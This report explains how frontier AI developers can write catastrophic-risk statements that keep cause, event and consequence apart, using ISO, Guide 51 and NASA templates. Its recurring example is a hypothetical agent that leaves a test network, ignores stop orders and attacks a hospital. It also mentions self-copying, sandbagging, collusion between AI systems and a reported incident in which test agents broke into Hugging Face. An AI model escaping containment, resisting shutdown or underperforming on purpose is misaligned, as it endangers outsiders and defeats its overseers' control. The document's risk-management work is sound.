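# How to structure catastrophic-risk statements for frontier AI developers

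## What a risk statement is and why AI catastrophes are hard to put into one

A risk statement is a sentence or short structured entry in which an organisation sets out what could go wrong, why, and with what result. It separates the cause (a fact or condition that holds now), the event (which may or may not happen) and the consequence (the harm that would follow if it did). The nearest official term is "risk description", which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defined in 2009 as a structured statement that usually has four elements: sources, events, causes and consequences. ISO left the term out of its 2022 vocabulary, but the IADC Lexicon, an oil-drilling glossary, preserves the definition in its entry *Risk Description*.

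The companies that build the most capable AI systems particularly need risk statements, because the failures they worry about most are rare, very harmful and easy to describe vaguely. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses "frontier AI developers" for organisations that design and train complete frontier systems, meaning general-purpose systems at or beyond the current best. In 2024 these were a handful of private companies. The term excludes firms that build products on someone else's model.

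Frontier AI developers publish most of what they say about severe risk in safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies for assessing and limiting the dangers of their strongest models. By 2024, sixteen companies had promised to publish one. A typical framework names a few dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and sets levels of model ability at which the company will add safeguards. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards and finds that they tend to leave their definition of risk implicit. As a result, a reader may not know whether the heading "cyber offence" refers to an ability of the model, an attack, or the damage.

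Risk statements belong in a risk register, where an organisation records them with their ratings, owners and actions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says the register should also include the scope and assumptions behind each entry, the method used to identify it, and a history of changes.

In a hypothetical case, a developer is testing the hacking skill of an AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps by running software tools. The practice network is connected to the internet so that engineers can install software. The agent might use that connection to break into a hospital's computers, and patients might die because their treatment is delayed. The internet connection is a cause, the break-in is an event, and the deaths are a consequence.

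### The vocabulary

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) adopts ISO's current vocabulary unchanged and is free to read. It defines a "risk source", which this report calls a cause, as anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with other things. An event is an "occurrence or change of a particular set of circumstances", and a consequence is the outcome of an event that affects objectives. Likelihood is the chance of something happening. The term is deliberately broad and covers both measured frequencies and personal judgements, whether expressed in numbers or words. "Probability" is narrower and means a number between 0 and 1.

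Some of the notes under these definitions matter more than the definitions. One event can have several causes and several consequences, so the hospital break-in might need more than one entry in the register. An event can also be the absence of something expected, such as a monitoring system that fails to raise an alarm. And an event can itself be a risk source. This is sensible, since most accidents are chains of events, but it means that readers can classify a phrase as a "cause" or an "event" only by its place in the chain.

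### Two meanings of risk

"Risk" has two different official definitions. ISO 31000 (ISO, 2018), the general risk-management standard, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", an effect that can be good or bad. *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), the guide for writers of safety standards known as Guide 51, defines it as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. Harm here means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.

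Under the first definition, harm to the hospital's patients counts through its effect on the company's objectives. It may well count, because ISO allows for health and safety objectives and a company can adopt "no injury to outsiders" as an objective. But the definition also permits a risk register that lists the break-in as a lawsuit, a lost customer or a delayed product launch, and that treats the benefit of finishing the test early as an effect of the same uncertainty. By contrast, an author who works from Guide 51 has to start with the injury to patients.

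The two traditions also differ over who decides how much risk is too much. ISO's general vocabulary defines "risk appetite" as the amount and type of risk that an organisation is willing to pursue or retain. Guide 51 defines "tolerable risk" as the level that people accept in a given context, in light of society's current values. For harm to people who never agreed to bear it and don't share in the gain, tolerable risk is clearly the better starting point. ISO's own family of documents has long supported this choice. BSI's *Risk management vocabulary guidelines for use in standards* (2002), the British edition of an earlier vocabulary, refers readers to Guide 51 for safety matters. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) combine the two traditions, taking the sequence of steps from ISO 31000 and giving Guide 51 priority on content.

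Guide 51's list of harms, "health, property or the environment", does not fully cover catastrophes. Buhl and colleagues count serious disruption of the social and political order as catastrophic, along with tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The list covers the failure of a country's institutions poorly, so a developer who has that outcome in mind needs to add it explicitly.

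### Three questions from 1981

Behind both definitions lies an older and simpler scheme. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that a risk analysis answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet (s, p, x): a scenario, its probability and a measure of the damage. The risk is then the whole set of triplets,

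R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N.

The scheme caught on in a field that had no agreed definition of risk. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalled that a Society for Risk Analysis committee set up to define "risk" gave up after four years and advised authors to define it for themselves. Kaplan illustrated the scheme with a fire or explosion that had a likelihood of 0.01% and would cause $100,000 of damage, two injuries, some environmental problems and a loss of reputation. The approach is still in use. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, characterises risk by the probability and consequences of failure scenarios and cites the 1981 paper for it.

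Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula "probability times consequence". A one-in-ten chance of ten deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths both come to one expected death, but they are very different risks. They preferred "probability *and* consequence", which keeps both numbers. Keeping them separate is most of the reason to write a statement for a catastrophic risk, since a single score hides how severe the harm could be.

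They also distinguished risk from hazard. The ocean is a hazard even if nobody sails on it, while the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small in a liner. A model that can write attack code is likewise a hazard, but "The model can write attack code" is not yet a risk statement because it describes no event or harm.

The triplet does not separate cause from event, because "What can happen?" covers the whole scenario. This works for an engineer adding up the dangers of a reactor, but less well for an AI developer, because the cause is often the part the developer can change immediately. A statement that does not identify the cause separately gives the risk owner, the person answerable for the risk, nothing specific to act on.

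### What "loss of control" can mean

"Loss of control", a standard heading in discussions of AI catastrophe, means different things to different people and can fill any of the three places in a risk statement. The wording in this table is invented.

| "Loss of control" as | Statement | What the developer would do |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Because staff cannot reliably stop agents once a test has started, an agent may break into a hospital's computers, and patients may die. | Build a working stop mechanism, or hold off the test until there is one. |
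| Event | Because the test network has a route to the internet, an agent may leave it and go on acting after staff order it to stop, and patients may die. | Close the route, limit the agent's passwords and watch its traffic, so that escape becomes less likely. |
| Consequence | Because agents hold wide access to company systems, one may copy itself to outside computers, and people may permanently lose the power to direct or shut down AI systems. | Prevent the copying, and prepare with others to find and shut down copies before the loss becomes permanent. |

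The responses follow ISO's list of ways to treat a risk, which includes removing the source, changing the likelihood and changing the consequences. In the first row, control is already missing, so staff can test the stop mechanism now and don't need a forecast. In the second, the loss of control is uncertain, and someone has to estimate how likely it is. In the third, the uncertain event is the harm itself. If that harm is permanent, it can't be repaired afterwards, so all useful work has to happen before it occurs or before it becomes permanent.

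Likelihood estimates are also hard to compare when the event is not clearly defined. Two managers who both put "loss of control" at 5% may seem to agree, even though one means an agent that ignores a stop order for ten minutes and the other means the end of human authority over machines.

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) points out that risk sources can have sources of their own, and suggests treating those that do as intermediate risks. An agent's escape can then be the event in one entry and a cause in another, but it cannot be both within one statement.

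### Why AI catastrophes resist the form

Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate their frequency. In civil aviation, by contrast, the American standard allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which Ziosi and colleagues convert to about one in 114,155 years of aircraft operation. Aircraft fly enough hours to check such a figure against experience, at least roughly. AI developers can use smaller incidents to estimate the likelihood of the early steps towards a catastrophe, for example by counting how often their agents leave a test network. But these incidents give little idea of how often such an escape would lead to mass death.

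A risk statement can include a probability even when there are few past cases. Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief, and they connect the two with a basket of a thousand numbered coupons. "Probability 0.632" means the confidence you have that a coupon drawn blind will be numbered 632 or lower, and you can use the same scale for something that will happen once or never. The scale gives experts a shared meaning for a number but no evidence for it, so two experts can understand "one in ten thousand" in exactly the same way while neither has much basis for it. Kaplan's later example of laboratory mice shows how much evidence very low rates require. If a hundred mice take a dose and stay healthy, you can rule out a high rate of illness, but you need thousands of mice to tell one very low rate from another. Similarly, a developer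 can rule out a high incident rate after a hundred test runs of an agent without incident, but can't tell one very low rate from another.

A list of scenarios can also miss one that nobody thought of. Critics of an American reactor study objected that a finite list of accidents cannot cover infinitely many possibilities. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this and added an "other" line to the table, with its own probability. They also noted that the objection applies equally to every alternative, including not building the reactor. That is fair, though the "other" line presumably deserves more weight for a technology a few years old than for one with decades of operating history.

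Causes can also change. A statement about an AI model can go out of date with the next release, unlike one about a pump that the factory keeps making unchanged. It can go out of date even sooner, because what a model can do also depends on its instructions and the tools its users connect to it. Makers of medical devices have a milder version of this problem. Under their standard, they can reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only after systematically examining how the differences might affect the occurrence of hazardous situations. Ziosi and colleagues note that some frontier developers also rely on comparisons with earlier models, and that it is unclear whether they make any such check. The cause therefore needs a model version and a date, and someone should review the entry when a new model is released.

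The probability of harm also depends on conditions outside the company. In Guide 51, it depends on exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibilities of avoiding or limiting the harm. In the invented test, how many hospitals the agent can reach depends partly on the developer's network and partly on the hospitals' networks. The developer can study whether the agent attacks. But whether anyone dies depends on whether the hospital notices, has backups, and has nurses who can work from paper for two days. The developer controls none of these conditions and may know nothing about them. More generally, Koessler and Schuett note that catastrophic AI risks involve a combination of technical, economic, political and societal factors, not only the failure of single components.

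The outsiders may know even less. Kaplan and Garrick count simply being aware of a danger as a safeguard. They give the example of a man in Los Angeles who didn't know that someone had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. If asked whether it was risky to reach in, he would have said of course not. A hospital that has never heard of the test is just as unaware of its danger, so an author who assumes an alert defender is assuming a safeguard that may not exist.

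### Threat models, thresholds and safety cases

Three other devices in frontier safety work resemble risk statements closely enough to cause confusion.

A threat model describes who or what could cause harm with or through a model, by what route, and what they would need. It can be many pages long and have many branches. For the invented test, it would cover the agent's skills, the passwords within its reach, the weaknesses of hospital networks and the steps between them. A risk statement takes one uncertain event from the threat model and gives it a cause, a consequence and a place for its likelihood.

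A capability threshold is a level of model ability, such as breaking into well-defended networks unaided, at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. It doesn't specify an event or who would be harmed. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe such thresholds as a proxy for risk that often neglects outside factors, such as who is trying to do harm. A risk threshold is closer to a risk statement because it limits likelihood and severity directly, but it sets how much risk the company will accept, whereas a risk statement describes what may happen.

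In a safety case, a developer argues step by step, with evidence for each claim, that a particular system is safe enough for its intended use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one that aims to show that the system does not pose an unacceptable risk, defined as a probability of at least one in ten million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. A risk statement does not have to prove that the system is safe or judge whether it is. "An agent may leave the test network and break into a hospital" can be accurate about a system that is safe enough to test, if the safety case shows why the break-in is sufficiently unlikely or the harm sufficiently small. The sketched safety case also allows for a year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts around the model, and for a limited amount of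 further training. Once the system exceeds those margins, the developer must prepare a new case.

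## Sentence templates that keep cause, event and consequence apart

The easiest way to make a writer separate cause, event and consequence is to provide a sentence with a blank for each. Project managers have had such a template since at least 2000, and NASA uses several similar ones. These templates were designed for problems like late deliveries and broken instruments, so they need some changes before they suit a danger to hospital patients. The rules for filling in the blanks mostly need less change than the blanks themselves.

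### Hillson's template

Hillson (2000), in *Project risks*, proposed the template "As a result of [cause], [event] may occur, which would lead to [effect]." He meant it to prevent what he considered the most common error in risk identification, which is listing causes, events and effects together and calling all of them risks. In his template, the cause is a definite fact about the project, and the effect is a change in how well the project meets its objectives, such as a late milestone or an overspent budget.

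One of his examples concerns a project that uses novel hardware. As a result, unexpected errors may occur when the team puts the system together, which would lead to overspending. A team that names the errors as the risk can build a prototype, run stricter checks beforehand, bring in experienced staff or leave more slack in the schedule. A team that names "novel hardware" as the risk can't remove it, because the project requires the hardware. Naming "overspending" doesn't help either, because the team will overspend only if something else goes wrong first.

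Mixing up causes, events and consequences also distorts risk ratings. Teams usually rate a risk by how likely it is and how bad it would be. A cause is already a fact, so its probability is 100% and it ranks above every genuine risk when managers sort by likelihood. An effect has no probability apart from the event that produces it, and only describes the impact. In the hacking test, "the practice network has an internet connection" would score 100% and "the agent breaks into a hospital" perhaps 1% (a made-up figure).

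Hillson adds that listing causes as risks damages the credibility of the exercise, because teams often can't do much about them and the supposed risks appear to go unmanaged. This applies less to AI developers. A space project may have no choice about its hardware, but engineers can often close a network connection in an afternoon. Hillson also counts removing the cause as a way to avoid a risk, and notes that fixing a shared root cause can address several risks at once. So developers should assign an action to each cause, but not a likelihood rating.

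Writers can check a draft by its verbs. Causes take the present tense ("is", "has", "has not"), events take "may", "might" or "could", and effects take "would". Hillson concedes that people often use "will" or "could" for effects instead, and that effects are the hardest part to word unambiguously in English.

The verb test catches a common fault, a "might" in the cause clause, but it doesn't show whether the clauses describe different things. In one of Hillson's own examples, a plan calls for ten people and only six are available, so the team might not complete the work in the required time and could be late. Every verb is correct, but failing to finish in time is the same as being late, so the sentence has no separate event. Hillson's commentary on the example is better, because it identifies the risk as the team being too small for the work.

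### NASA's versions

*Guideline for Performing Risk Assessments* (Leitner, 2024) sets out a similar three-part sentence that engineers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center use. It opens with "Given the [CONDITION]", then names an [INTERMEDIATE CONSEQUENCE] that may follow, and closes with "resulting in [CONSEQUENCE]". The condition is the cause. Despite its name, the "intermediate consequence" is the event, meaning the immediate, direct result if the worry comes true, such as the failure of a capacitor. Because few people outside the project know what the capacitor does, the consequence describes the damage in terms they can understand, such as the mission failing to collect the promised infrared images.

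The first edition of NASA's *Risk Management Handbook* (2011) gives an agency-wide template with four parts: "Given that [CONDITION], there is a possibility of [DEPARTURE] adversely impacting ..." The departure is an undesired change from the plan, and the asset is the thing it damages. In the handbook's example, the condition is that scientists know little about the atmosphere of a Planet X and the spacecraft carries radioactive material. The departure is that the atmosphere may differ from what they expect when the spacecraft uses it to slow down, which may put the craft on a poor trajectory. The asset is the spacecraft, and the consequence is that it breaks up and contaminates the planet.

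The handbook adds a slot for the asset so that managers can see more easily which part of the organisation is responsible. It adds a slot for the departure so that the writer has to describe a scenario, with an event that comes before the harm. The handbook prefers this to a shorter form used elsewhere, "Given that [CONDITION], it is possible that [CONSEQUENCE]". Many casual statements about AI risk take the shorter form. For example, "Given that the model can write attack code, people may die" contains a fact and a harm, but a risk owner would not know what to prevent.

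The second edition of the *NASA Risk Management Handbook* (Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues, 2024) keeps the four parts but changes some of the linking words and adds a fifth part, the affected objective. It also changes the meaning of "consequence" from a failure to meet the organisation's requirements, as it was in 2011, to the bad state in which the asset ends up. In one example, a solar flare may knock out a component, which can spoil the data that a system receives and transmits. This affects the goal of understanding astrophysical mysteries.

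| Template | Cause | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson | "As a result of" a definite cause | an uncertain event "may occur" | "which would lead to" an effect on objectives |
| Leitner, for Goddard | "Given the" condition | "there is a possibility that" an intermediate consequence "will occur" | "resulting in" a consequence |
| NASA, first edition | "Given that" a condition holds | "there is a possibility of" a departure "adversely impacting" an asset | "thereby leading to" a consequence |
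| Dezfuli and colleagues, second edition | "Given that" a condition holds | "there is a possibility of" a departure "affecting" an asset | "which can result in" a consequence, "adversely affecting the achievement of" an objective |

The second edition also has a separate sentence template for risks with no clear story behind them. The template starts from a "leading indicator", such as the complexity of a design, that has accompanied unknown or underappreciated risks in the past. The writer can then record that the indicator has passed a warning level without inventing a particular accident. This seems more useful to AI developers, who expect to miss some scenarios, than a bare "other" line in the register, but only if they have an indicator with a track record, and at present they would have trouble finding one.

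The "asset" slot in NASA's template needs changing for AI. In both editions, the asset is part of the organisation's own portfolio, but a hospital harmed by an AI system is not part of the developer's portfolio. In the Planet X example, the asset is the spacecraft, although the planet suffers the contamination. A developer can put the injured party in this slot, but then the slot no longer shows who should manage the risk. The hospital can't own a risk that the developer creates, so the entry also needs a named risk owner.

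Both editions tell writers to ignore any later response and describe the consequence as if nobody intervenes. NASA admits that this makes some statements artificial, since managers would rarely leave a known problem unaddressed, but the aim at this stage is to record the concern. If an existing contingency plan looks inadequate, the departure should include its failure. An AI developer that follows this rule cannot understate the harm in its risk register by assuming that somebody will notice the agent and shut it down.

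The two editions differ over risks that nobody can do anything about. The first has eight questions for checking a statement, including whether anyone can make the departure less likely or the consequence less severe. If the answer to any of them is "no" or "unknown", the statement is invalid. In the second, that question is no longer on the checklist. Instead, the writer notes beside the statement whether the risk is actionable and, if it isn't, explains why. The newer rule is clearly better for catastrophes, because a developer who can't think of a remedy for a possible disaster has even more reason to keep track of it.

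### Goddard's rules for filling the blanks

People can still put the wrong thing in a template's slots. Leitner's (2024) training slides, *Writing good risk statements and critical thinking in risk*, pair several bad first drafts with corrections. One draft, about a contractor called TRW, begins "Given that TRW might deliver the avionics box late" and goes on to say that testing may not finish on time and the launch may slip. The corrected version uses a fact as the condition, that about 20% of the contractor's avionics staff left in the last two months, and makes late delivery the event. Leitner says the condition must exist today and should be indisputable.

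A condition can be true but useless. "Given that we are using parts, it is possible that they will fail" applies to every spacecraft. Leitner accepts the sentence if the parts have a known history of failure, because that is a reason to expect failure more than usual. He rejects a draft about a power converter whose sample failed a test at 5,000 g, since the mission would never expose it to more than 50 g. He also rejects one about commercial parts that the government has not screened, because a lack of screening is not a history of failure.

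Rejecting missing knowledge as a cause makes sense for mass-produced parts, because their normal failure rate is known. A new AI model has no such record, so "nobody has tested whether the agent attacks outside machines" may belong in the cause slot.

Another rule is that no slot may contain "if" or a second risk. In a real example from Leitner, engineers had switched off a chip's protection against static electricity. The proposed risk statement warned of "a possibility that if" a later check found the surrounding unit highly sensitive to static, there would be "an increased risk" of a damaging discharge. A manager assigning a likelihood to this sentence could be rating the result of the check, the discharge or the damage. Leitner calls such likelihoods arbitrary. The revised version says that the unit may suffer damage during an ordinary discharge, resulting in severe degradation of the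 mission.

Leitner points out that the revision still assumes that discharges will happen and that the other protections, such as wrist straps and mats, will all fail. Engineers could reasonably dismiss the risk because of those protections or list them as ways of reducing it, but the notes beside the entry should record which they chose. Otherwise, two people may rate the same sentence with only one of them counting the wrist straps.

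Each statement should also have a single consequence. Leitner gives a first draft in which a suspect part may fail, "resulting in resources to recover or mission failure", then splits it into two statements. In one, the part fails during ground testing and the project spends resources to recover. In the other, the part passes those tests but fails in orbit, and the mission loses key science. The split changes the event as well as the consequence, because the harm depends on when the part fails. Leitner's guideline allows two consequences in one statement only when they combine seamlessly at the same level of severity. Otherwise they need different ratings and usually different remedies.

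AI developers should be able to record possible bad decisions by their own staff in the risk register. In the Goddard advice, Leitner suggests leaving such risks out where possible and dealing with them directly inside the project. That suits AI developers badly, because when a company is hurrying to release a model, a manager who approves a test without checking the network is one of the more plausible ways for the test to go wrong.

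### One smoke alarm, two statements

A case from Goddard shows how the single-consequence rule affects a decision. An internal short circuit set an office smoke alarm on fire. Investigators found a flaw that would make 1% of that class of alarm fail once in seven years. Between 200 and 400 offices and other facilities had an alarm of this class, and replacing them all at the ordinary pace would take a month. Leitner asks whether that pace is acceptable.

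Suppose there are 400 alarms. Then about four have the flaw, and each of those fails on average once in 84 months, so the chance of a fire during the replacement month is roughly 4/84, or 4.8%. Goddard's assessors put the chance that such a fire spreads far enough to do moderate damage at one in three. Danger to people starts earlier, with toxic smoke for example, and for that they used one in two. The two calculations are:

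- moderate damage to facilities: 0.01 × 1/7 × 1/12 × 1/3 × 400 = 1.58%
- serious injuries: 0.01 × 1/7 × 1/12 × 1/2 × 400 = 2.38%

(The exact product in the first line is closer to 1.59%.) Each result has its own risk statement, and the statements differ only in the consequence, since the cause is always the flawed alarms and the event is always that an alarm catches fire during the month.

The damage to facilities is a "programmatic" risk, meaning it could lose the organisation money or time. Goddard's scale for such risks starts at 2%, so this one, at 1.58%, is "noncredible" and needs no formal management, though Leitner remarks that being so close to the threshold may prompt faster replacement. The risk of injury scores 4 out of 5 for likelihood and 4 for severity, which requires emergency action to replace the alarms or otherwise reduce the danger.

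The different responses come from Goddard's much stricter scale for safety, not from the gap between 1.58% and 2.38%. In another of Leitner's examples, a 2.4% chance that a bolt fails in a vibration test gets a likelihood rating of 1, the lowest, because the failure would cause only delay and expense. Almost the same percentage gets a 4 when people may be hurt. The assessors could apply the safety scale only because injury had its own statement. Had they written "resulting in damage and injuries" and rated it as a programmatic risk, the danger to staff would have scored 1. An AI developer could make the same mistake by writing "patient deaths and legal costs" in one entry and rating it on a scale meant for legal costs.

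Leitner's guideline is also inconsistent about what the percentage measures. In one place, the first half of the sentence, from condition to event, establishes the likelihood, so both statements should carry 4.8%. But the glossary defines likelihood as the probability of the consequence, and the smoke-alarm calculation follows the glossary. NASA's 2011 handbook keeps the steps separate by measuring the consequence as the chance of missing a requirement once the departure has occurred. Applied to the alarms, its method would give 4.8% for the fire, then one in three for the damage and one in two for the injuries. This method is better for AI because developers can test the early steps but not the final harm, and a single percentage hides which part is guesswork.

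Goddard's 2% cut-off needs care too. "Noncredible" does not mean impossible, and Leitner says that such risks may still deserve study, especially when their likelihood is very uncertain. A developer who copied the cut-off would probably delete most catastrophes from its register. Goddard itself does not apply it where lives are at stake. For a sounding rocket with an unstable engine, it dismissed the danger to people nearby only after an analysis put the likelihood far below one in a million.

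Goddard seldom writes risk statements about safety. It generally handles threats to people through hazard reports and controls that aim to remove the danger or make it noncredible. Goddard has therefore used the templates much more for risks to budgets, schedules and instruments than for risks of death.

### When the event has already happened

All of these templates put the uncertainty in the middle part of the sentence, the event. Abdolmohammadi (2025), in *Practical Approach in Project Risk Definitions*, objects that it can lie in any part, including the cause or the effect. In his main example, a contractor has withdrawn from a project for political reasons, but nobody knows how far this will disrupt the schedule. Some experts would call the withdrawal an "issue", a problem that has already occurred, and take it off the list of risks. Abdolmohammadi replies that it would be an issue only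 if its effect were also certain.

In *Risks with 100% Probability*, Hillson (2014) explains that he used to believe every risk had a probability below 100%, but later decided that the colleagues who argued otherwise were right. One type of risk that can have 100% probability is variability. Project Manager's *Can a risk have 100% probability?* gives the example of a trial that will certainly take place and that the team plans to finish in 15 days, but that could last anywhere from 10 to 20. Another type is ambiguity, which Hillson (2012), in *Risk is More Than Uncertain Future Events*, traces to imperfect knowledge. For example, a company launching a product does not know how competitors and customers will react.

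The contractor example is weaker than it looks. In one version, the contractor's work should start in three months, and Abdolmohammadi words the risk as "due to" a selection process that may take longer than that. He finds nothing uncertain in the event slot because he has put the uncertain part in the cause slot. The example fits the template easily with the uncertain part in the event slot: because the contractor has withdrawn, finding a replacement may take more than three months, which would delay the work.

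Variability is harder to fit into the template because no particular event has to occur. Abdolmohammadi gives the example of pressure tests on pipes, which take more or less time depending on the quality of the welding. A writer can turn the range into an event by choosing a limit, as in "the tests may take more than 20 days" (an invented figure). This gives managers something to rate and act on, but a one-day overrun then counts the same as a month-long one, so the entry should keep the range in its notes.

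Abdolmohammadi's own solution is a longer sentence, in which any number of causes and events, certain or uncertain, "led" or "may lead to" one another until they change the project's objectives. One of his examples runs from a badly judged tender through an unqualified contractor, poor engineering, revised lists of materials and late purchases to a late project. Readers can see every step and tell which ones have already happened, but "the likelihood" becomes ambiguous. If three successive steps each have a one-in-two chance of following from the step before, the whole chain has a one-in-eight chance, and a manager asked for the likelihood could honestly give either number. A long chain is useful in a threat model, but the register works better with one piece of it, chosen so that the uncertain step is in the middle.

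The objection does describe a situation an AI developer could face. Suppose the agent broke into a hospital's computers last night and nobody yet knows whether any patient has been harmed. The old statement now describes an issue rather than a risk, but Leitner points out that the two can exist together, for instance when someone is already injured and the activity is still going on. The developer can write a new statement with the break-in as its cause: "Because the agent entered the hospital's computers last night, doctors may be working from altered records this morning, which would lead them to give patients the wrong drugs."

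### How much of the sentence to keep

Hillson sees the template mainly as an aid to thinking, no longer needed once the team has found the genuine risk, and he does not insist that the full sentence go into the register. A team can record all three parts if the register has separate fields for cause, event and effect. If it has only one description field, he recommends recording the event alone, to avoid confusion. In Leitner's procedure for Goddard, by contrast, the assessor writes out the whole statement before estimating any likelihood.

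Goddard's practice is safer for catastrophic AI risks. "The agent may break into a hospital's computers" is a valid event, but someone who reads it a year later can't tell whether the agent could still reach those computers over the internet, or whether the author was worried about patients or lawsuits. Hillson's shorter entry suits a small project where everyone was at the meeting, but developers have to review their entries with each new model, often with different staff.

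### A first draft and a correction

The following draft for the hacking test is an illustration, with most of the usual faults:

> Given that the agent might be able to hack real systems, there is a risk of loss of control if monitoring fails, resulting in harm to hospitals, legal action or damage to the company's reputation.

The cause in this statement is a guess, because it contains "might". "Loss of control" could mean several things. The "if" adds a second uncertain event, the failure of the monitoring, which has its own likelihood. The three consequences belong on different scales, and "harm to hospitals" could mean anything from a slow website to deaths. A busy committee might still approve the statement because it sounds responsible.

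A corrected version, also an illustration and with fictional numbers, might read:

> Because the practice network has an open route to the internet and the agent reached outside machines in 2 of 40 earlier runs, the agent may break into a hospital's computers unnoticed during the two-week test, which would kill patients by delaying their treatment.

Staff can check both parts of the cause today, and the earlier runs give a reason to worry about this agent more than most. The monitoring failure is now part of the event, expressed by the word "unnoticed". The event has a time limit, like the month in the smoke-alarm case, so two people who estimate its likelihood are at least estimating the same thing. Legal action goes into a separate entry, with the same cause and event and its own severity rating.

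The "would" in the last clause is too strong, because a hospital with good backups might get through the two weeks without any deaths. Hillson's template has no way to express that uncertainty, so the entry needs two likelihoods beside it, one for the break-in and one for deaths once the agent is inside.

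## Stating the cause: what the model can do, tends to do and is allowed to do

The corrected statement for the hacking test gives two causes. The practice network has an open route to the internet, and the agent reached outside machines in 2 of 40 earlier runs. Engineers can easily close the route, but they would probably have to retrain the model to change its behaviour. Sorting causes by type lets a developer see which ones it can change and what evidence would show that each one holds.

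### Five kinds of cause

The most useful public checklist of causes is in the *Safety and Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter covers only the most advanced models. It lists 37 causes, which it calls "systemic risk sources": 14 capabilities, 10 propensities (tendencies to behave in certain ways) and 13 "affordances and other" sources.

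The last group is too mixed for a risk statement, because it combines a model's access to tools with criminals' motives. It makes more sense to split it into access, weak safeguards, and outside actors and conditions. The right-hand column of this table is invented.

| Kind of cause | Examples from the Code | In the hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Offensive cyber skills, long-term planning, recognising an evaluation | The agent can break into computers like a hospital's. |
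| Tendency | Disregard for the law, resistance to changes in its goals, collusion with other AI systems | The agent sometimes leaves the practice network to finish a task. |
| Access | Tools, computing power, physical systems | The network has an open route to the internet. |
| Weak safeguard | Little human oversight, removable guardrails, poor infrastructure security | Nobody watches the agent's traffic at night. |
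| Outside actors and conditions | The number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors; vulnerable surroundings | Some hospitals run outdated software. |

A capability is easy to confuse with a tendency. An agent that stays inside the network during a test may be unable to leave, or it may be able to leave but not try. Staff can find out which by repeating the test and telling the agent to get out. Suppose it escapes in 30 of 40 runs when told to and in 2 of 40 unprompted (both invented figures). This is more worrying than the unprompted result alone, because the agent is able to escape, and a harder task or a different instruction might make it try more often. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI tests this capability by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet from inside its research systems.

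Company safety frameworks concentrate on capabilities and tendencies. Ziosi and colleagues find that many pay less systematic attention to access and the setting in which a model runs, which can hide how a developer's own choices affect the risk. This gap is serious because access is often the cause a developer can change fastest. OpenAI changed its models' access after July 2026, when agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, because it can't yet fully rely on them to behave as intended. It also concluded that it should not depend on isolation alone, and it monitors its models in most settings. So a statement about an agent under test should usually cover both its access and the safeguards around it.

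For deliberate misuse, the cause should include an attacker, and "malicious actors" is too vague to rate. The Code's glossary has a better description, written for companies that need to protect their models from theft. It compares non-state attackers to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, and who have attack infrastructure but no existing access to the target. Whoever writes the risk statement can look for evidence that such groups exist, but also needs separate evidence of motive, such as past attacks on hospitals, because most people with the necessary skills don't want to use them that way.

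Some of the Code's entries need rewording before they can serve as causes. "Inappropriate use of the model" is something that may happen, so it is an event. Another entry, capabilities that could cause persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights, identifies the capabilities only by their consequence. Entries also overlap. For example, a model's ability to evade oversight and the level of human oversight describe the same weakness from two sides. This matters little if authors use the list to search for causes and then write down the specific fact they find. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI, recommends using its own overlapping categories in this way.

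A checklist mostly turns up causes its writers already had in mind. To find others, a team can work backwards from the harm. In the fishbone method, the team draws the harmful event as the head of a fish and adds possible causes as the bones. Koessler and Schuett recommend it for AI but warn that it works badly for causes that interact, such as competition between companies. In another method, the hazard and operability study, the team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a plan. For the hacking test, the team might use "more" to ask whether the agent has more passwords than it needs, and "no" to ask whether there are hours when no one is on duty.

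### When the capability is only an inference

A cause should be a fact that holds today. Anyone with the right permissions can check whether a network has an open route to the internet. Capabilities can't be observed directly, so staff have to infer what a model could do under other conditions from the tasks they have seen it complete.

Success on a test supports a much firmer conclusion than failure. If the agent breaks into a faithful copy of a hospital network, it can almost certainly break into others like it, unless it had seen the answers beforehand. If it fails, it may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it too few attempts, too little computing time or poor tools. Ziosi and colleagues warn that tests can miss abilities for all these reasons, and that small changes in a prompt can alter the result. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

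The European Commission asks companies that sign the Code to minimise both problems. Their testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario, and must give the model tools like those it will have in use. Even so, a developer can rarely state as fact that "the model cannot break into a hospital", though it can state a test result such as "the model broke into a copy of a hospital network on 4 May" (an invented example).

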